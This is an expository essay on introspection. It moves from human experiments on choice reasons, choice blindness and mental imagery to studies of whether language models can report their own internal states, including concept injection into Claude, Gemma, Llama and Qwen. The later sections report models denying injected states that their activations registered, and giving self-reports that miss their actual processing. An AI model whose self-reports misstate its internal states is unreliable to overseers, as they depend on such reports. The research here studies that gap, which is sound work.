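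The same reply protects other theories of content. When people think of water they notice no biological functions and no inner code, but they might not notice them even if their thoughts depended on both. How much a report supports a theory depends on how much likelier the report is if the theory is true:

odds after the report = odds before it × P(report | theory true) / P(report | theory false)

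Suppose that 99 people in 100 would notice no resemblance even if the resemblance theory were true, and that all 100 would notice none if it were false. A report of noticing no resemblance then multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.99, which hardly changes them. Positive impressions can be weak evidence too. If someone seems to see pictures in her mind, this gives little support to the theory that her brain stores pictures if a brain that stored descriptions would give her the same impression.

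Introspection is better evidence about things it responds to. It responds to pain, for example, so a person who feels none has excellent evidence that she isn't in pain. Psychologists have therefore tried to find out which facts about the mind affect people's reports, starting with the reasons behind their choices.

### Reasons for choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

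In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled the chance, from 10% to 20%, that they would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

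Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would be a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application from a would-be counsellor. They varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged the applicant and then said how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements. The correlations were:

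| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports agreed with the outsiders' whether or not the reports were right. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting an accurate report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's, which is in effect a test for privileged access.

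A serious weakness of the experiment is that each reader saw only one version of the application, so the results show the coffee's average effect on readers but not its effect on any one of them. Each correlation also rests on just five averages. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might do better if told in advance to watch how they were deciding.

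### Reasons for choices nobody made

The article became one of the most cited in the study of consciousness, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody had built a research programme on it. They had already found a way to study individual reports, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

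Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Including switches they later claimed to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They explained the switched choices as confidently, and in as much detail, as the real ones. Some mentioned features that only the new face had. Others must have been remembering the original face, such as those who praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches.

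Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness. It appeared to show people sincerely inventing reasons, and so to support the view of Carruthers and others that we interpret ourselves. But a participant who doesn't mention a switch may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 41 people, who chose between colour photographs. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. When the experimenters later explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet, they correctly picked 115 of 135 switches they hadn't mentioned. One participant had been obviously surprised by the wrong picture but still gave reasons for choosing it, thinking this was part of the experiment.

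If most silent participants were like this one, they knew what they had chosen and kept quiet to be cooperative. Social pressure affects whether people report a switch. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which Johansson and his colleagues had used. In a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, 23 people later picked out only 20 of the 68 face switches they hadn't mentioned at the time. Their pupils widened more after a switch than after a normal trial, which suggests surprise, but this also happened after switches they neither mentioned nor picked out later. They may have noticed these switches and forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded without their noticing anything. So some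 choice blindness for faces may be real, though probably much less than the original 13% suggested.

A false report can also become true. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of theories of consciousness, cites an experiment in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a moral survey, and their attitudes then shifted. Someone who later reports the new attitude may be right, but partly because she has already defended it as her own.

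The best recent evidence on whether people know the reasons for their choices is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes. The researchers estimated from each person's choices how much weight she gave each attribute, and compared these weights with the ones she reported. The average correlation for an individual was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

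Morris and his colleagues also applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test, in which observers studied another person's choices and estimated her weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers' by about 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although the observers had seen every choice and had money at stake. The choosers must have had some information that the observers lacked. Introspection is the obvious source, but the choosers might also have remembered what they had liked in past homes and films.

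These results are consistent with the stocking experiment. The attributes were all visible, each was a sensible reason for choosing a home, and the experimenters had told people to pay attention to how they chose. Under these conditions people know a good deal about what influenced them, but they don't know about influences they would never think to look for, such as the order of stockings on a table. And knowing how much the size of a home mattered doesn't tell anyone how the brain represents size.

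### What is in mind at the moment

People can describe an experience correctly even if they are wrong about its cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might have felt the four pairs, found the last one softest and chosen it for that reason. She could report all this correctly without knowing that the pair seemed softest because she felt it last.

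Nisbett and Wilson credit people with private knowledge of their sensations, emotions and plans, and of what they are attending to. They describe this as access to "content", by which they mean what is going on in the mind, not what a representation stands for.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tried to collect such knowledge systematically. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), he describes opinion on introspection as polarised, with Nisbett and Wilson on one side and Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who trusted what people say when they think aloud, on the other. In Hurlburt's method, a participant carries a beeper that sounds at random times. At each beep, she notes what she was experiencing just before it, and within a day he interviews her about her notes. She doesn't have to explain or generalise, and she has little time to forget before she makes the notes.

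In 2008, Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey published results from 30 students. Inner speech occurred in 26% of the samples and images in 34%. In 22%, the students reported having a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. In one of Hurlburt's examples, a woman wonders whether a friend will arrive in his car or his truck, without any words or a picture of either vehicle in her mind. Such reports are awkward for Carruthers's view, which requires some sensory clue from which people can work out what they are thinking.

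Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, though the name describes only the experience. The woman may be right that she experienced no symbols, but her report gives us almost no reason to doubt that her brain was using one for the truck, because she wouldn't have experienced an unconscious symbol.

In "The Unreliability of Naïve Introspection" (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes about even their current experience, and that they do so in favourable conditions. Many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. If they stare straight ahead while someone moves a playing card in from the side, they find they can't identify it until it is almost directly ahead. Schwitzgebel also asks readers to imagine the front of their house and say how stable the image is and how much of it is sharp at once. Many hesitate, although they are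 supposedly experiencing the image as they try to answer.

Hurlburt can reply that the mistake about vision is a general belief, the kind his method avoids. The hesitation about the house is harder to dismiss, because it concerns one image at one moment. In 2007 Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel published a book in which they interviewed a young woman about what she was experiencing each time a beeper sounded. Schwitzgebel still suspected that her assumptions about what experience must be like strongly influenced her answers. Neither man could prove the other wrong, because nobody else had access to her experience.

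There is some independent evidence for what people report about their mental imagery. According to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, a 2025 study, about 4% of people have aphantasia, which means they can't form conscious visual images at will. Researchers usually identify them by asking them to rate how vivid their images are. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine something bright. *Missing images* cites evidence that this response is weaker in people with aphantasia, and that imagining something has less influence on what they see next. Few people know about these effects, so participants are unlikely to be producing them on purpose.

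This supports broad claims about conscious content, such as that someone did or didn't have an image in mind a moment ago, but not detailed ones. Schwitzgebel's doubts about the detailed claims seem justified.

### Pictures in the head

A map and a list of directions can represent the same route in different formats. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about the format of mental images, and many people conclude from introspection that the images are pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that much discussion of imagery still assumes this, often implicitly.

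Some famous experiments seemed to confirm the impression. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of figures made of blocks and asked whether they showed the same object from different angles. Answers took about one second when the figures had the same orientation, and the time rose steadily to more than four seconds when one was turned by 180 degrees. Participants said they turned one figure in their minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* counts such results among the main support for the picture theory.

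Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had people memorise a map of an imaginary island with a hut, a well and other landmarks. Participants pictured the map, focused on one landmark and scanned across to another. The scan took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map. Kosslyn concluded that mental images are depictive, meaning that parts of the image stand for parts of the object and distances in the image correspond to distances on the object.

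Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1981 that the times could have come from what people know about seeing. Someone asked to imagine scanning a map tries to imagine looking across a real one. She knows without thinking about it that looking farther takes longer, so she takes longer when the distance is greater. She could do this with a mental description of the island and no mental picture. When Pylyshyn's participants instead imagined a light going off at one landmark and coming on at another, distance no longer affected their times. According to *Imagery, Mental*, he reasoned that a built-in mechanism that scanned at a fixed speed would not change with people's beliefs and goals.

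Reaction times alone were never likely to settle this. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that a theory of pictures can be converted into a theory of descriptions that makes the same predictions. Suppose that, on the picture theory, a process E turns a stimulus s into an image, T rotates the image, and D reads a response from the result. The response is then D(T(E(s))). Now take any code f that pairs each image with exactly one description, and define a rival theory in which:

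- E* turns the stimulus directly into the description f(E(s))
- T* turns the description of each image into the description of its rotated version
- D* reads from each description the response that D reads from the matching image

The rival theory gives the same response to every stimulus, because

D*(T*(E*(s))) = D(T(E(s)))

To match the reaction times as well, each step in the rival theory, T*, must take as long as the step it replaces. This can look contrived, and critics objected that T* might be absurdly complicated. But participants' reports of their images didn't help decide between the theories, because "I turned the figure in my mind" was one more response that both could predict.

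Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) argued that knowledge of the kind Pylyshyn described could not fully explain the results, and that evidence about the brain was crucial. The early visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is laid out roughly like a map, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the scene. If people use it to imagine things, some of their mental images are partly depictive.

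People seem to use the early visual cortex sometimes when they imagine things. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) cites a study in which Kosslyn and others stimulated this area and found that it plays a causal part in imagery. It also cites Paolo Bartolomeo's argument that a region further along, the left fusiform gyrus, matters more. Nadine Dijkstra's *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* concludes that the early visual cortex represents fine detail in imagery much as it does in seeing, but only when people imagine such detail, which they often don't. In one experiment she describes, people imagined someone knocking a ball off a table, and most later said they hadn't imagined basic details such as the ball's colour. This doesn't show whether they imagined the scene as a description or as a picture, since a pencil sketch can leave out colour too.

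People with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, provide the best test of introspection here. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, a 2024 brain-imaging study, asked people with strong and weak imagery to remember pictures briefly. Researchers could reconstruct the pictures from activity in early visual cortex equally well in both groups. Even in people with no imagery at all, the information there matched how precisely they remembered. Other results conflict with this, and the systematic review mentions a study in which the signals in people with aphantasia carried less sensory information or had changed in form. But if the 2024 finding is right, someone can correctly report having no image and still be using a visual representation of the picture.

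In a 2024 mental rotation study by Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson, people with aphantasia took longer than others to compare rotated figures but made fewer mistakes. Their answers also became steadily slower as the angle increased. Most of them said they had compared the figures feature by feature and hadn't turned one as a whole. So the well-known increase in response time with angle doesn't require a conscious picture, and people who do seem to turn a picture can't conclude that turning it causes the increase. Whatever we know about the format of mental images comes mostly from studying brains.

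### The content of an unconscious symbol

Suppose a volunteer in a memory experiment has to remember some stripes. A scientist works out from activity in her visual cortex that they tilted to the right, and she says so too. Only the scientist has learned what the activity stands for, though, and he did it by comparing that activity with stripes she had looked at. She used the activity to remember the stripes, and Burge's argument guarantees that if she judges that she is thinking of stripes that tilt to the right, she is. But she can't pick out the activity itself, so she can't find out by introspection what it stands for.

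People do have some information about how reliable their perceptions and judgments are. In many tasks they are more often right when they feel more confident. This looks like the chess robot's tuner, which records when the vision system is reliable. But in reviewing the human research, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that confidence can track accuracy without any metarepresentation.

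A simple model of perception shows how. Suppose that someone has to say which of two lights is brighter. Her visual system produces a number x, whose true average is 1 if the left light is brighter and −1 if the right one is, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. She answers "left" if x is above zero and "right" if it is below. If each light is equally likely to be the brighter one, the chance that she is right is

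P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

When x is 0.2 she has about a 60% chance of being right, and when x is 2 she has about a 98% chance. If she reported high confidence whenever x was far from zero, her confidence would track her accuracy very well. To do this she needs only x, which is about the lights, and no further state about x.

People's confidence in their judgments probably depends on more than how well they perceive. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and his colleagues adjusted a visual task so that all 32 participants got about 71% of the answers right, yet the participants still differed greatly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people predict how well they will remember something partly from how familiar it feels, with no access to the memory itself. Even someone whose confidence was perfectly accurate would learn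 from it only when to rely on a symbol, not what the symbol stands for.

A person's introspective reports can still help someone else interpret her brain. A frog cannot tell us whether it is thinking of an insect or of food, but a person can, and an interpretation of her brain should make sense of what she says. Her statement is evidence in the same way as her reaching for a fly swatter or a fork. If she says she is thinking about food, but everything else she does with the symbol makes sense only if it stands for insects, the interpreter should conclude that her report is wrong.

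## What experiments on language models show about introspection

Experimenters have much more direct access to a language model's internal representations than to a person's. They can record the model's internal states, change them while the text it reads stays the same, and ask it what is going on inside it. If its answer changes with the state, they know that the state affected the answer, though not yet how.

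A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the token's activation at that layer. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to go with certain concepts. To find the pattern for bread, a researcher can ask the model about bread, record an activation, and subtract the average of the activations for other words. This leaves a list of numbers, v. The researcher can then inject the concept while the model is reading something else, by adding v to the activation h:

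new activation = h + αv

Here α is the injection strength. The pattern is a vehicle, and its content is bread if the researcher has interpreted it correctly.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Models learn from many human descriptions of inner life, so they can write fluent ones without access to their own states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had done so. Gemini replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. A test of introspection therefore needs questions that a model can't answer from its training data.

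Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict how they would respond to a prompt. A question might give the words "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of questions about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35%, so the gap remained.

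The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no further training on questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So it wasn't just repeating a memorised description of its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. To give the second character of its answer, Llama would first work out the answer and then pick out the character. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because they had to reply immediately and probably couldn't compose a whole story internally. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when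 asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Self-simulation resembles Gareth Evans's account of how people know their own beliefs. In his account, a person who is asked whether she believes there will be a war answers by considering whether there will be one. Similarly, a model that simulates itself answers a question about its behaviour by starting to produce that behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation gives the model access that an outsider lacks, but doesn't require it to represent any of its own representations.

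The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o has a weakness, which is that any model resembles itself more than it resembles a different one. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with near twins, such as versions of the same model that started training from different random numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so its preference between two sentences, a and b, has a direct measure:

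preference for a = log P(a) − log P(b)

The researchers also asked each of 21 openly available models which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model can introspect, its answers should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. The models judged grammar well whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, so they had understood the question. Yet the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and was no higher than its similarity to other models would predict. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, even in random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for them to agree on.

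The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves. Their control is also demanding, because if a model predicts itself by simulation, another model that behaves the same way can predict it just as well by simulating itself. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed comes close to comparing two such models, since the extra training left GPT-4o nearly the same, and its predictions fitted the later version better. So models can probably learn to use their own processing to answer simple questions about what they would do, but the models in these studies, which date from 2024 or earlier, didn't do so reliably without training.

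Singh and colleagues describe a more carefully controlled success by Dillon Plunkett and others. The experiment resembles the study in which people reported how much each feature of a home had mattered to them. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose products on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Each customer had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples included the choices but not the weights. When the two models were asked for the weights in a separate conversation, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without this training could only guess. Training the models to report accurately raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of product. But the original training may have stored a fact about each customer's weights that the models later looked up. Those stored facts would resemble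 the engineer's file in the chess robot, although training would have produced them rather than a person.

### Inferring a setting from one's own text

Comșa and Shanahan defend a less demanding notion of introspection. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud fails this test, but they argue that a correct report of the model's sampling temperature can pass.

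Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The model gives each possible token i a score, zᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to

e^(zᵢ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the model chooses the higher-scoring word about 98% of the time, and at 1.5 it does so about 79% of the time. High temperatures therefore make the text more erratic. Gemini has no direct access to the setting, but it can look at what it has written and judge whether the temperature was high or low.

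Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that a woman who learns from a thermometer that she has a fever hasn't introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, Gemini doesn't introspect when it infers its sampling temperature from its own text, because anyone else could read the text and make the same guess.

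Researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Google by asking for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Every model nearly always called its temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

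Song and colleagues are right about this case, because a model that judges its temperature from its own text is like the woman who discovers she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror. But their definition oddly implies that a model would stop introspecting on an internal state if an engineer invented a way to read that state with less computation, even though nothing inside the model had changed. The definition works better as a test of whether asking a model about itself is worthwhile, which is the practical question they mainly care about.

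### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether Anthropic's Claude models could report a concept that he had injected into their activations. He set four criteria for introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
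- *Internality*: this influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has an internal state about the first state. An urge to say "love" isn't enough, because the model also has to register that it has a thought about love.

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey used the patterns for 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could work out from its own text that something was pushing it towards bread.

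At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one. A successful report is therefore quite informative. Even if the true false alarm rate were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with seeing none in 100 trials, such a report would multiply the odds of an injection by 0.20/0.03, or nearly 7. The absence of a report would multiply the odds by only about 0.8.

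The model failed in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. A strong injection of "dust" made it mention a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one. In another trial it first denied any injected thought, then wrote about amphitheaters and changed its answer. This last case doesn't meet the internality criterion, since the model may have only noticed its own words. The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that condition, 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the injected concept.

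To test whether an injection makes a model say "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Another test checked whether the model claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the concept. The prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be much stronger than patterns for words before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

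Lindsey also tested whether injections just made models misread their input. He injected a word such as "bread" while the models read an unrelated sentence, and separately asked them to name the word they were thinking about and to copy out the sentence. All the models did both far more often than expected by chance.

The most interesting test resembles the experiments on choice blindness, in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of "bread" into its activations at a point before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect. So the model seems to have based its false claim on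 a record of its earlier state, which the injection had altered, though it made up the reason it gave.

### Passing a test without looking inside

Other studies have tested models' reports of states that arise without an injection. Li Ji-An and colleagues designed a test in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. A model may be able to do this without reading its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the model's initial encoding of the input words, before any layer had processed them, and it did at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B. When they created labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

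A related study tested whether models could predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted what they had learned, such as by stating that Rome is the capital of France. Llama 3 70B picked the correct strength of its belief in the true answer, out of three levels, 46% of the time. A classifier given only the initial encodings of "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the sentence, scored 50%. So a model can guess a label like this from the words in the prompt, even if researchers have to look inside the model to work it out.

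Concept injection avoids this problem because the words stay the same, but Singh and colleagues raise a different one. Lindsey compared only normal trials with injected ones, and in these trials "someone has altered my activations" is true exactly when "something is unusual" is true. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but nobody altered its activations.

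Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B at first seemed to repeat Claude's success, often detecting injections and rarely raising false alarms on normal trials. But they also frequently described the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers let them choose among "altered input", "altered activations" and "neither", Llama did about as well as chance and tended to choose "altered activations", while Qwen tended to choose "neither". Google's Gemma 3 27B also failed. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

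This is good evidence that these models detect something odd and can't tell where it came from, but it doesn't show that they have no access to their own states. A man who hears a voice in an empty room might notice that it is strange, and even what it says, without knowing whether he imagined it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that passing their test wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense either. A circuit that triggered the sentence "someone has altered my activations" whenever certain activations grew too large might be very reliable without representing those activations *as* representations.

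They suggest two standards for better evidence. The state that detects the problem should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, not only to one telltale cue such as large numbers. Other parts of the model should also use that state as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer. The chess robot's tuner meets this second standard because its record of false reports leads the robot to ask for a closer look.

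### The machinery behind a detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Internal features that the researchers call gates are active by default and push the model to answer "no". Many features in earlier layers each respond to a particular kind of injection, and together they can turn the gates down, which lets the model answer "yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

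For about 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts tested, the model noticed both an injection that pushed it from one concept towards the other and an injection that pushed it the opposite way. A single "say yes" direction could not explain this. Weaker or smaller models may differ. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections make small models more likely to say "yes" to questions in general, even to whether the Moon is made of green cheese. A "yes" from a small model is therefore poor evidence of introspection, but the results for Gemma and Claude need another explanation.

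The model answers "no" by default, but evidence of disturbance can override that default. This roughly fits Singh and colleagues' proposal that the model is detecting anomalies. The components that detect anomalies may also have a more ordinary use. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), they help a model report signals that arise in its own processing. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access before any special training.

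Gemma's ability came from the later stages of its training. Before those stages, the model reported detecting an injection on about 42% of trials without one, and no more often on trials with one. Macar and colleagues found that another model, OLMo, first detected injections reliably after training on pairs of better and worse answers, although nobody had trained it to do so.

Asking a model *where* a disturbance occurred gives a different picture. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which one it was. They also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to find the altered sentence from the activation at the point where the model was about to answer. The scores at three stages of training were:

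| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model learned to answer well without the later stages of training that detection seems to need. But the probe did much better than chance even before the model had learned anything, because a strong disturbance leaves a trace that the network's basic design carries forward to later tokens. A correct answer may therefore require little more than picking up a trace that is already easy to read, though Rubin and colleagues didn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. They found that the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they introduced the disturbance six layers later, so one low score doesn't prove that a model is unable to do the task in general.

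Under the stricter definition, even an accuracy of 89.6% wouldn't count as introspection in this experiment if an outsider may record activations and train a probe in advance. The probe is more accurate than the model's own answer and needs fewer than half of the model's 64 layers.

### When a model denies a state

Companies often train models to deny having thoughts, and this affects the results. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. When they instead added a single learned pattern to Gemma's activations, detection improved by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used in training, with no false alarms.

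Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect an injection that had ended before the model was questioned, so that it could rely only on stored activations. The model almost always denied that anything had happened. Yet converting the activations of its middle layers directly into words revealed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers, so a model can deny an injection even when its activations contain information about it. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, reported detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

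Other states go unreported however the researchers ask. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives the clearest example, a model whose behaviour changed when researchers injected a pain state. They could still detect the state where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. But no way of asking produced more reports than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Whether or not the state deserves the name "pain", the study shows that a state can influence what a model does, and be available where it forms its answer, without appearing in what it says about itself.

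A negative result like this is worth little if the test would miss real reports. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, dealt with this by including a model that other researchers had trained to detect injections. The test measured its performance as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The trained model scored 5.15, which is what it would score by catching 99.5% of injections and raising false alarms on 0.5% of normal trials. So the test can recognise success, at least when success is this obvious.

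### Detecting a state, naming it and knowing what gives it content

A model that correctly says "I detect an injected thought about bread" may be combining two separate abilities, one to detect that something is out of place and another to identify what it represents. Detection is a limited form of what McDermott called introspective access, since it gives the model information about its own processing and not only about the world. Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed random patterns that had no known meaning, so a model can detect a state without showing any sign that it knows what the state represents.

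A model can also name an injected concept without detecting the injection. Macar and colleagues started Gemma's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and had Gemma finish the sentence. It named the right concept about 58% of the time, although it detected only about 40% of the injections on its own. This happens because the pattern for bread, for example, makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the topic, so a model that has to name a concept will often name the right one. Lindsey also thinks that naming the concept is unsurprising once a model has noticed an injection.

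This kind of naming is like the judgements Burge defends, in which a thinker reports a thought by reusing its content. The injected pattern supplies the word, so no second symbol has to describe it. The report therefore has a better source than an engineer's file or a general belief about language models. But the model can make it without recognising the pattern *as* a representation of bread. Such recognition would take a metarepresentation, and Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence of one.

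Scoring a name as correct also depends on how researchers interpret the pattern. They decide that a pattern stands for bread, for example, based on how they obtained it and how it affects the model's text. Lindsey admits that it may have other meanings for the model. If the model answers "toast", either the model or the researcher could be wrong. Deciding which would require looking at what else the pattern does in the model, just as interpreting a frog's brain requires looking at more than whether flies are present.

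An injection changes which pattern is active without changing what any pattern stands for. To test whether a model's reports follow the content of its symbols, researchers would have to retrain it so that the pattern for bread played the role that the pattern for rope used to play, then inject the bread pattern and ask the model about it. The closest experiment is the one in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its new behaviour, but that concerned what GPT-4o would write, not what its symbols meant. If a model passed the new test by answering "rope", that would show that its report depended on the pattern's new role, but the model might have given that answer only because the pattern now made it more likely to write "rope".

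None of these tests measures whether a model knows what makes a pattern stand for bread. A model could give an excellent answer by discussing Millikan and Burge, but it would have learned this from text by their readers and critics, not from its activations. If content externalism is true of language models, a model couldn't find the answer in its activations anyway. Suppose one model were trained on everything people on Earth wrote about water before anyone knew chemistry, and an identical model were trained on the same words written on Twin Earth. The two would have exactly the same activations and give the same reports about them, even if one was thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ.
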